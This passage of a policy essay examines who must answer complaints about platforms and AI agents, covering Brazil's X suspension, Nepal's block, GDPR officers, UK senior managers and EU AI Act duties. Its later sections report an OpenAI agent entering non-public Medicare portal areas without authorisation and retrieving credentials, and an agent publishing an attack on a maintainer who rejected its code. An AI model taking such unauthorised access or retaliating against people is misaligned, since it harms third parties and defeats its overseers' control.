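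Moraes then tried to have the papers served on X's legal representative in person. The court officer found that the telephone number did not work and that the representative had left the post. X named his successor, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, but gave only an email address for her, and nobody replied. On 16 August, Moraes gave the company 24 hours to comply. If it failed, Conceição would face arrest and a fine of R$20,000 a day, and would lose her position as the company's administrator.

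X closed its Brazilian office the next day but kept the service available. It said that it was protecting its staff and that they had no control over which content the platform blocked. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X until it obeyed his orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Anyone who used a virtual private network to reach the site also faced a daily fine. Other justices upheld the suspension. ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension*, an Associated Press report, identifies the missing representative as the immediate trigger.

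X named a representative again on 20 September, choosing Conceição, who worked for an outside business services firm with a two-page website. X paid R$28.6 million in fines, and Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, according to Tech Policy Press. He had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and made the company responsible for X's fines. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Brazilian media attributed Musk's retreat to that pressure.

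An unusual clause in the new contract required prior written instructions from the company for any action by X that would create obligations for Conceição, according to ABC News' *X requests it be reinstated in Brazil after complying with judge's orders*. If a judge blamed her again, she could use the paperwork to show that the decision was not hers. But the clause protects her by recording that she cannot act alone, whereas Brazilian law, as Moraes quotes it, expects a foreign company's representative to have the power to resolve any question.

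X claimed that its Brazilian staff had no control. Moraes replied that the local company promoted the platform and earned money from it, and that Brazilian law makes a company's administrators answerable for their own faults. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible in Brazil, but it does not show that Conceição could have blocked any accounts.

### The governments' case

Without a representative, a foreign company may be able to ignore a country's courts while it does business there. Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a representative with authority to receive court papers, partly because having to ask a court abroad to deliver them can make a lawsuit impracticable. The legal scholars whom Moraes quotes add that a company beyond the reach of the authorities would have an unfair advantage over domestic competitors.

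India and Russia made similar arguments. In a statement reproduced by TaxGuru, India's IT ministry told Twitter that only the sovereign could make law. According to a note attached to the Russian law, even the local units of Google and Apple were not official representatives of their parent companies. The Russian government used the argument in bad faith, but it is correct, though limited. The baker whose business was damaged by a false post would also struggle to sue a network that nobody could serve with legal papers.

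The argument justifies requiring an address and someone with authority to accept papers there, but not jailing that person for what the company decides. Brazil's experience suggests that courts do not need that threat. Moraes's threat to arrest Conceição led X to withdraw its staff, and X complied only after it had lost access to more than 20 million users. Suspension had also worked in 2022, when the Supreme Court suspended Telegram for having no representative and the service returned once it named one, according to Congresso em Foco.

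Suspension also does serious harm, because millions of people lose a service through no fault of their own. Freezing Starlink's accounts is hard to defend too, since Starlink was a separate company with its own customers and shareholders. Before taking either step, a court could seize the platform's advertising income in the country or bar local businesses from buying its advertisements. Russia's law, despite its faults, allowed restrictions on advertising and payments as well as blocking.

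### Nepal blocks 26 platforms

Nepal went straight to blocking platforms. A 2023 government directive required social media companies to register with the communications ministry and appoint a local contact, a resident grievance officer and someone responsible for self-regulation. Most large foreign companies had not done so by August 2025, when the government, relying on a Supreme Court order, gave them seven days to comply. On 4 September it ordered 26 platforms blocked, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X. TikTok, which had been banned for nine months in 2023 and 2024, had registered and stayed online.

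On 8 September, thousands of mostly young people protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed 19 of them. The government lifted the block that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day while protesters burned government buildings. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

The block triggered the protests but was not their only cause. Young Nepalis had been sharing posts about corruption and the luxurious lives of politicians' children for weeks, and many saw the registration demand as a way to silence those posts. The companies also had some reason to hesitate to register, because a bill then before parliament proposed prison terms for some online speech.

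The platforms had no grievance officers in Nepal whom the police could arrest, so the government's penalty fell on users, who lost the apps they used to talk to relatives working abroad and to run small businesses. The government's demand for a local person to whom Nepalis could complain was reasonable, but enforcing it this way cut off the people it was supposed to help.

### Data protection officers

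The EU's data protection officers show how a law can protect post-holders from their employers. The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint one. They must publish the officer's contact details but need not publish the name, and anyone whose data they hold may contact the officer.

Article 38 bars the company from instructing the officer on how to carry out these tasks and from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing them. It also requires the company to provide the necessary resources and to let the officer report directly to its highest level of management. The officer advises and monitors, but the company remains responsible for complying with the GDPR.

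Twenty-five European data protection authorities jointly surveyed organisations and their data protection officers in 2023. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, published the results of more than 17,000 replies in January 2024. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed, that their tasks were clear and that nobody instructed them on how to do the work. But the authorities also found organisations that had not appointed an officer when the law required it, officers with too little time or money, officers with conflicting duties, and officers who did not report to top management.

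These results are encouraging, but response bias probably makes them look better than the reality. Organisations that ignore their officers are less likely to complete a regulator's questionnaire, and officers who answer through their employer may not mention being overruled.

Regulators and courts have also enforced the officers' independence. In 2020, Belgium's authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk and audit departments, so he was partly supervising himself. In a 2023 case involving the German company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice held that an officer cannot also have a role that involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. In 2022, it allowed Germany to keep a stricter rule, under which an employer needs a serious reason to dismiss an officer even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data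 protection.

The officer's protection is strong partly because a company loses little by promising not to interfere with someone whose advice it can reject. Grievance officers are supposed to decide complaints, so the same protection would matter more to them, and companies would probably resist it harder.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain took the opposite approach with its banks. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to get a regulator's approval for each top manager and to file a statement of that manager's responsibilities. Insurers joined in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original design would have made managers prove that they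 had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in December 2020. About 95% of those surveyed said it had a positive effect on behaviour, but they were answering their own supervisor, so the figure is weak evidence. It is still plausible that managers will read documents that carry their names, and firms had to settle in advance who was responsible for what.

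Penalties have been rare. In May 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The next prominent case came in April 2023, when the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier running the bank's new computer platform was ready. TSB had moved its customers' accounts to the platform in April 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts for days or weeks. Regulators also fined the bank £48.65 million.

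Abarca could have asked the supplier harder questions and advised the board to delay, so he was penalized for something he controlled. The bank's fine was about 600 times as large as his. The regime may punish so few people because it deters misconduct, or because investigators find it too hard to prove that a manager acted unreasonably. The survey and the number of fines don't show which is true. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes, mostly to approvals and paperwork, intended to halve the burden on firms.

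### The moral crumple zone

People with much less control than Abarca had can also be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which responsibility for an automated system's failure falls on a human who had limited control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

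One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that the system's design had made the pilots' mistakes more likely, while public accounts focused on the last people to touch the controls.

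A grievance officer can end up in the same position without touching any controls. Suppose a network's software rejects 10,000 complaints a week and the grievance officer's name appears at the bottom of every reply. She has two assistants, cannot change the software's settings, and has to ask an office in another country to restore a post. When the software refuses to remove Asha's picture, the newspapers, the police and Asha will all have the officer's name. The company can replace the officer, announce that it has taken action and leave the software unchanged.

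Conceição's case was more extreme than those of Elish's operators, who sat in front of the machine. She appears to have had no part in running X's moderation when Moraes threatened to arrest her. Law can therefore create a crumple zone by appointing someone to take the blame, even someone no one would otherwise have thought to blame.

### Which powers and protections would help?

The existing posts combine power, protection and punishment in different ways.

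| Post | Power | Protection from the employer | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's chief compliance officer | Must be a senior employee; the rules list no specific powers | None in the rules | Liable in proceedings over users' posts if the company fails in its duties |
| EU data protection officer | Advises and monitors | No instructions; no dismissal for doing the job | None for the company's breaches of the GDPR |
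| Head of compliance under the DSA | Monitors; reports directly to the management body | The management body must approve removal | None under Article 41 |
| British senior manager | Runs the area concerned | None specific to the post | Fine or ban for failing to take reasonable steps |

India's officer is in the worst position. The rules require the officer to be senior, which usually brings some influence, but give her no right to a budget, to information or to overrule colleagues. Only the company is guaranteed a hearing before any liability is imposed. A test like the British one would be a modest improvement, since an officer could escape blame by showing that she had warned the company in writing and asked for the staff she needed.

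A warning helps the officer more than it helps the complainant. To correct a wrong decision, the officer needs the authority to change it and access to the evidence and software behind it. The company could still overrule her, if a named director did so in writing and gave reasons. Conceição's clause has the officer document her lack of power. This rule would instead make the company document its interference, and a court could see who made the final decision.

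Protecting officers from the state requires different rules. Officials should penalize the company for its own decisions, through fines or seized income, and should be able to prosecute an officer only for her own wrongdoing, such as destroying evidence. Police should need a judge's approval before they summon an officer over a user's post. Maheshwari got a judge's help only after the police had issued two notices, and his employer could afford good lawyers. Companies could also appoint a firm to accept legal papers, as the DSA allows, though Brazil's order required even a firm to name the person in charge of it.

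Publishing an officer's name makes this harder. It lets users know that a particular person is responsible, but it also lets an angry crowd or a police force know whom to look for. A company could publish a job title and a direct line answered by a person, and give the name only to the regulator, as the DSA requires for heads of compliance. Complainants like Asha would lose little, because they need a decision from someone with the authority to make it.

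None of these rules would have helped the Google executive in Moscow. The agents at her hotel were not using a power that a statute could have limited, and a Russian court probably would not have stopped them. Where courts cannot restrain the police, a company's only reliable protection is to keep no employees in the country. People there then lose the local office that could have answered their complaints.

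## Whom can someone harmed by an AI agent complain to today?

The answer depends mainly on whether they know who runs the agent. A customer can complain to the company they dealt with and, if it refuses to help, take it to court. An organisation whose computers an agent has entered may not find out until the agent's owner tells it. Someone whom an agent attacks in public may never learn who runs it. In the three cases below, no law gave the injured side a named officer who had to decide its complaint by a fixed date, as Indian law gives Asha when she complains about a social network.

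### A customer and an airline's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

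After weeks of correspondence, he sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the software, but the airline still refused the refund.

He then went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small disputes in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), it ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. By the tribunal's account, Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked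 the linked page, finding that he had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

The tribunal's order came a year after the employee admitted the mistake, and many people would have given up on C$650 by then. The employee agreed with the complaint but either could not or would not pay the refund. Moffatt had no one inside the airline with both the power and the duty to correct the mistake.

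This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Moffatt's claim also depended on his being a customer. He won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The man whom the garage's agent pursued for somebody else's bill could not use this claim, because he bought nothing from the garage and never believed what the agent told him.

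The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an AI agent, but the reasoning extends easily to software that acts for a company. If an airline's AI agent had booked Moffatt on the wrong flight, the airline could hardly have blamed the agent.

A more recent Chinese case went the other way. In June 2025 a general-purpose chatbot gave a user named Liang wrong information about a university. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was not. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan. In a ruling that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that software cannot make a legally binding promise and that the chatbot's promise did not count as the company's own. It also found that the provider had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

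Neither tribunal treated the software as a legal person. The results differed because the companies offered different services. Air Canada had put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, while Liang's provider offered a tool that would talk about almost anything, including a university with which the provider had no connection. A customer harmed by an agent's mistake is therefore in a much stronger position if the agent acts for the business that sells the product than if it is a general assistant.

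### A government agency and OpenAI

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of the agency's portal for Medicare statistics. For almost three months the agency did not know this had happened, so it could not complain.

OpenAI both provided and used the agent, which ran on an experimental model that the company did not intend to release. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company had given the model a research task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model could not find the figures through the public pages and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

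The dates below come from the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
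| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

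(Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States.)

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI seems not to have known about it for up to 54 of those days. It found the activity only because in July its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that incident led it to review billions of earlier training and testing runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days to tell the agency, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public.

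The 29-day delay is the hardest part to excuse. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the form of the notice were unacceptable.

OpenAI may have handled the matter as a flaw it had discovered in somebody else's system, although its own agent had already used the flaw to get in. That would partly explain the lack of urgency, but it is only an inference from the email. OpenAI wrote to an address that the agency keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, described a "security vulnerability", and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, much as an outside researcher would when reporting a flaw. The email's tone was also relaxed enough that TechRadar published an article about it, *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure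 email was weirdly cheerful*.

The email also turned out to be incomplete. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI's public statement eighteen days later, which Gibson reproduces, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. In between, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, assured Australians that the system had not been compromised in any way. No patient's records appear to have been exposed, so he was probably right to call the effects minor. But an organisation that relies on the agent's owner for the facts can get them wrong if the owner is still investigating.

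OpenAI's statement also named the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare as affected. The Institute's case seems to have been the mildest, because the agents tried and failed to get past its access controls and the material they downloaded was apparently public.

### What duty did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

No Australian law seems to have set OpenAI a deadline for reporting what its agent had done. Existing breach-notification laws mainly bind the organisation that holds the data, so they help little when that organisation does not know about the breach. Marles announced that a taskforce would examine whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether the law was adequate.

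The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not publish its findings that day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a report on a website that tracks incidents involving AI agents. One recommendation is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which suggests that no such duty exists yet. The review also asked for options for a possible new offence of failing to prevent harm of this kind.

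The recommendation commits ministers only to considering compulsory reporting, though The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as settled. Information Age expects legislation in 2027, and its November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* mentions a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

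Services Australia could reach OpenAI's security team, which had offered to brief it, and Albanese could speak to Altman. These contacts could explain what had happened and hand over evidence. But the agency had no right to be told promptly about the intrusion. A complaint officer at OpenAI would not have solved this, because people can't complain about an intrusion they haven't noticed. Only a duty on the agent's owner to report the intrusion without waiting for a complaint would have helped.

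The agency's arrangements were weak too. Its security centre worked around the clock, but OpenAI's email sat for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day. India's round-the-clock nodal contact is meant to prevent this kind of delay, and a similar contact would have been useful on both sides.

Most organisations would have done worse than Services Australia. If an agent altered a dental practice's appointment records, the dentist would have no security team to investigate and no prime minister to call Altman on her behalf. She might assume for weeks that her receptionist had made the errors. OpenAI publishes a running account of such cases in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, but the dentist would have to know the page exists and recognise her practice in it.

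### A software volunteer and an unknown operator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog. Shambaugh gives his account of what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog.

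The agent's records on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, show that it worked for 59 hours without a break, from a Tuesday evening until the Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. Later in that period it posted an apology but left the attack online. It kept submitting code to other projects and writing about its work, and for several days nobody admitted to running it. Shambaugh appealed for the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove ownership by posting a verification code on one of the agent's accounts.

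Somebody did come forward anonymously. The Shamblog reports that the operator set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, inside an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

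The operator said they supervised the agent very little. When it told them about a comment, they usually told it to respond without asking. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and after the attack drew criticism, told the agent only to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

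Shambaugh could try four contacts, apart from the courts.

| Contact | What it could do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Reply, apologise, remove the post | Any obligation to do so; the post stayed up after the apology |
| GitHub | Suspend the account, remove material, preserve records | Control over the agent, which ran on the operator's own system |
| The companies whose models it used | Stop serving the operator | A full view of the agent's conduct; the operator could also switch to another company |
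| The operator | Shut the agent down and delete the post | A name, an address and a duty to answer |

GitHub was the only one of these with a published place to send a complaint about the post. If Shambaugh had filed an ordinary complaint, GitHub might have deleted the evidence along with the attack. He instead asked GitHub to keep the account, so that there would be a public record. India's rule that platforms must keep removed material for 180 days would have let him have the post taken down without losing the proof.

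He also asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon went inactive on GitHub. He got that far because his posts had attracted a lot of attention. He writes that he recognised the author as an AI agent at once, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. Someone without those advantages could have found the attack while searching her own name before a job interview, with no idea where to begin.

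In the same week, the technology news site Ars Technica covered Shambaugh's story and attributed to him quotations that an AI tool had invented. It withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew which organisation to blame, and more than 1,300 of them commented on its statement. The other AI-written falsehoods about Shambaugh, published within days of the article, had an anonymous author who could have ignored everyone indefinitely.

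### Does it matter whether the agent acted alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote it. These figures are his judgements, not calculations, but he sets out his evidence.

The agent's long, regular run of activity suggests that it acted autonomously, as does the speed at which it produced posts of about a thousand words. The file that set its personality also suggests this, because it described the agent as a programming "God" and told it not to stand down. Shambaugh is unsure how much of that file the operator wrote, because the default version invites an agent to edit it. However, the operator is anonymous, nobody outside has seen the full logs, and the file could be an invention. The small chance that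 a person was posing as the agent is based on how new this kind of attack was and on an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

Which of the three accounts is true could matter a lot for liability. An operator who ordered the attack is in much the same position as any author of a defamatory post, while one who left an agent unsupervised might argue that they were careless at worst. It hardly matters for a complaint, because on all three accounts one person controlled the blog and could have deleted the attack on the first day. A duty to answer complaints could be based on that control, and Shambaugh would not have had to prove anyone's intent.

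The operator's status is a bigger obstacle. The operator appears to have been an individual running the agent as a private hobby, and so probably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer. Shambaugh has called for rules on identifying agents, tracing them to their owners and making operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules.

### When the stranger can name a company

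People who are not a company's customers have had mixed results against it, even when they could identify it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was negligent or that he had suffered a loss.

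In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg was stricter with xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. The court treated the statement as the company's own and provisionally barred xAI from repeating it. The outcomes differed largely because ChatGPT had answered one sceptical journalist in private, while Grok had posted publicly from an account xAI controlled.

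MJ Rathbun's attack was closer to Grok's post because it was public, named its target, and came from an account that somebody controlled. Campact could ask a court for an order because it knew that xAI ran the account, but Shambaugh had only a username.

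## Which laws already require a human contact for AI agents?

No general law in the EU, India, South Korea, Singapore or the United States requires everyone who runs an AI agent to provide a person who answers complaints about it. Several laws give people a right to reach a human in particular situations. For example, Europeans can ask for a human to step in if software refuses their loan application, and from 28 December 2026 customers of large companies in Spain can insist on speaking to a person. Other laws give the injured person an authority to write to, or remove an excuse defendants might use in court. Nearly all of these laws help only people who know who runs the agent, and many do not bind private individuals.

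### Complaining to an authority under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers based in the EU, and to those based elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, Article 85 has allowed anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces it. The man the garage's agent pursued for someone else's bill could therefore complain, even though he was never the garage's customer. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations among those who may complain.

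Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline, provides no compensation, and does not require the authority to decide the individual case or the garage to reply to him.

His complaint must also allege a breach of the Act, and chasing the wrong man for money does not breach it. The Act's heaviest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and collecting a garage's unpaid bills is not listed. He would have a better case if the agent had posed as a human employee, because Article 50 requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

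He might also struggle to work out where to send the complaint, because the right office can depend on whose model wrote the eleven demands. If the company that sold the garage its agent also developed the language model inside it, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, would usually have sole authority over that company. The AI Office also has sole authority over providers of AI built into the very large online platforms. If the company had built the agent on another developer's model, a national authority would be responsible. A complaint about the garage itself would go to a national authority in either case, because the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

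A complaint sent to the AI Office by mistake may still reach the right regulator. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, the office will tell complainants if their case falls outside its remit and may pass it to a national authority if they agree. The form asks for the complainant's name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noticed that the page lists fewer exceptions to the AI Office's authority than the amended Act, which also leaves systems provided by banks to national regulators.

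The AI Office has two narrower channels. The Commission published the first on 31 July 2026 for companies that build products on another company's model. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* page, it covers only breaches of the rules for those models. A start-up could use it if its agent misbehaved because its supplier withheld technical information, but it would have to complain under its own name about a company it depends on. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps the data for ten years after closing the file, and the supplier can see the file when it defends itself. The second channel is for whistleblowers, who can remain anonymous. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, dates it to November 2025 and explains that it is for people with a professional connection to the provider,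 such as employees, contractors and shareholders.

Scott Shambaugh, the software volunteer whom an agent attacked on its blog, would get little help from the Act even if everything had happened in Europe. Whoever ran the agent seems to have done so as a hobby, and the Act does not count private operators as deployers. The agent also ran on OpenClaw, which is open-source, and the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50. Shambaugh also could not have used the general complaints form to object to how the model companies met their duties, because those duties are in Articles 53 to 55, which the form excludes.

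A European agency in Services Australia's position would face a different exemption. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, and the agent that got into the Medicare portal ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, and the agency could argue that an agent working on live government websites was being tested in those conditions. OpenAI could reply that it was training a model and never meant to test it on anyone's portal.

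### Duties that start in December 2027

The provisions that would do most to put a person in charge of an agent are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

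Suppose a public hospital in Lyon uses an agent to screen job applications, and the agent rejects Asha, the physiotherapist. Once the duties apply, the hospital will have to

- give the job of overseeing the agent to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26);
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them (Article 26);
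- keep the agent's logs for at least six months, if it controls them (Article 26);
- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using the system, including its "complaint mechanisms" in case something goes wrong (Article 27).

Article 27 comes closest to requiring deployers to handle complaints. Under it, the hospital must describe its arrangements and notify the authority, but there is no deadline for answering complaints and no requirement that a human decide them. The article covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private companies are therefore exempt, and it would not have applied if a private gym had rejected Asha.

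The human overseer's job is to watch the agent, and Article 26 does not require the hospital to tell Asha who that person is. The overseer's authority to intervene could still help her indirectly. An overseer who noticed that the agent was rejecting everyone with a foreign degree could stop it, unlike the grievance officer described earlier, who could not change the software's settings.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. Lawyers can disagree about whether Asha could use it today. The hospital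 would argue that the rules classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so there is no high-risk system for her to ask about. She could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes recruitment. The hospital's argument seems stronger, because listed systems only become high-risk under Article 6, which was postponed.

Many agents could remain exempt after the start date. The Act will bind operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then only if the systems' designs later change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies update agents often, so a private employer may not keep this exemption for long, but it has a reason to describe each update as minor.

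The Act also requires some companies from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there. This rule has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with an exception for some open-source models, and will apply to providers of high-risk systems once their duties begin. The representative, which can be a firm, keeps documents and deals with regulators. Like the legal representative under the DSA, it has no duty to answer people such as Asha.

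Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which has also been postponed, requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner in the most serious cases. A deadline like this would have suited Services Australia better than a complaint form, since OpenAI took 29 days to report the Medicare incident after recording it internally. But Article 73 reports go to a regulator rather than to the organisation harmed, and an agent looking up health statistics probably isn't high-risk.

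Relying on listed uses is a broader weakness. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that the EU Act and the American state laws assess harm against categories fixed in advance, while an agent can cause harm outside them. They have consumers in mind, but the man with eleven demands on his phone is at least as good an example.

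### When data protection law requires a person

Asha has a better answer under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It binds the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts wholly automated decisions with significant effects, which can include rejecting a job application. If nobody at the hospital reviewed the agent's choice, the hospital could defend it only by showing that it was necessary for a contract with Asha, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent.

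If the hospital relies on a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. This right is meaningful only if the person who intervenes can change the result. The GDPR generally gives the hospital one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

The garage's agent wrote to a man's employer about a debt he does not owe, without anyone's approval. That could well have a significant effect on him. He has no contract with the garage and never consented, so Article 22 would probably forbid the decision altogether. But the article gives a specific right to a human only when a decision rests on a contract or consent, so although he has the clearest case of unlawful treatment, he has no express right to ask for one.

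The GDPR would give him other rights too. A controller that obtains someone's details from another source and uses them to contact him must give its identity and contact details no later than its first message. He could demand that the garage correct its records, and it would have to respond within a month. If it ignored him, he could complain to the data protection authority, and he could go to court if the authority neither handled his complaint nor updated him within three months. This right to complain is considerably firmer than the one in Article 85 of the AI Act. He could also claim compensation.

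The GDPR also treats private operators more strictly than the AI Act does. It exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a parish catechist's website, that publishing personal data on the open internet falls outside that exemption. A European who let an agent publish attacks on a named programmer could therefore be a controller under the GDPR without being a deployer under the AI Act. Freedom of expression might give the operator a defence, though a weak one if the attacks were false. The programmer would still need to know where to send a GDPR request.

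The GDPR protects individuals rather than organisations, so it doesn't help an agency whose portal an AI agent has entered. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities have all published on how the law applies to agents in general.

### Is an AI agent an intermediary?

India's IT Rules and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) both require a complaint channel, but they cover services that handle other people's content, not AI agents as such. Whether they apply to an agent therefore depends on what it did and where.

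Both laws cover posts on somebody else's platform, whether a human or an agent wrote them. If Shambaugh had been in Europe, he could have reported the attack to the company hosting the agent's blog, which would have had to decide whether to remove the post. In India, he could have complained to the host's grievance officer as "a victim". A cloud company that rents out the computer an agent runs on is also a host, though it may be unable to see what the agent is doing.

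It is harder to say whether these laws cover the company that supplies the agent. Under the DSA, a host stores information that its users provide. An agent provider might be a host for the instructions and files it stores for customers, but an email that the agent composed and sent to a stranger is not something the customer provided in any ordinary sense. India's definition of an intermediary is wider. It also includes anyone who provides a service relating to another person's electronic record, so it could cover a company whose agent sends messages for its customers. The February 2026 amendment imposes duties on intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic images, which suggests that the government thinks a company can offer generative AI and still be an intermediary.

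If so, an Indian agent provider would already need a grievance officer, and a stranger could complain to that officer. The garage would still not need one, because it uses the agent for its own business.

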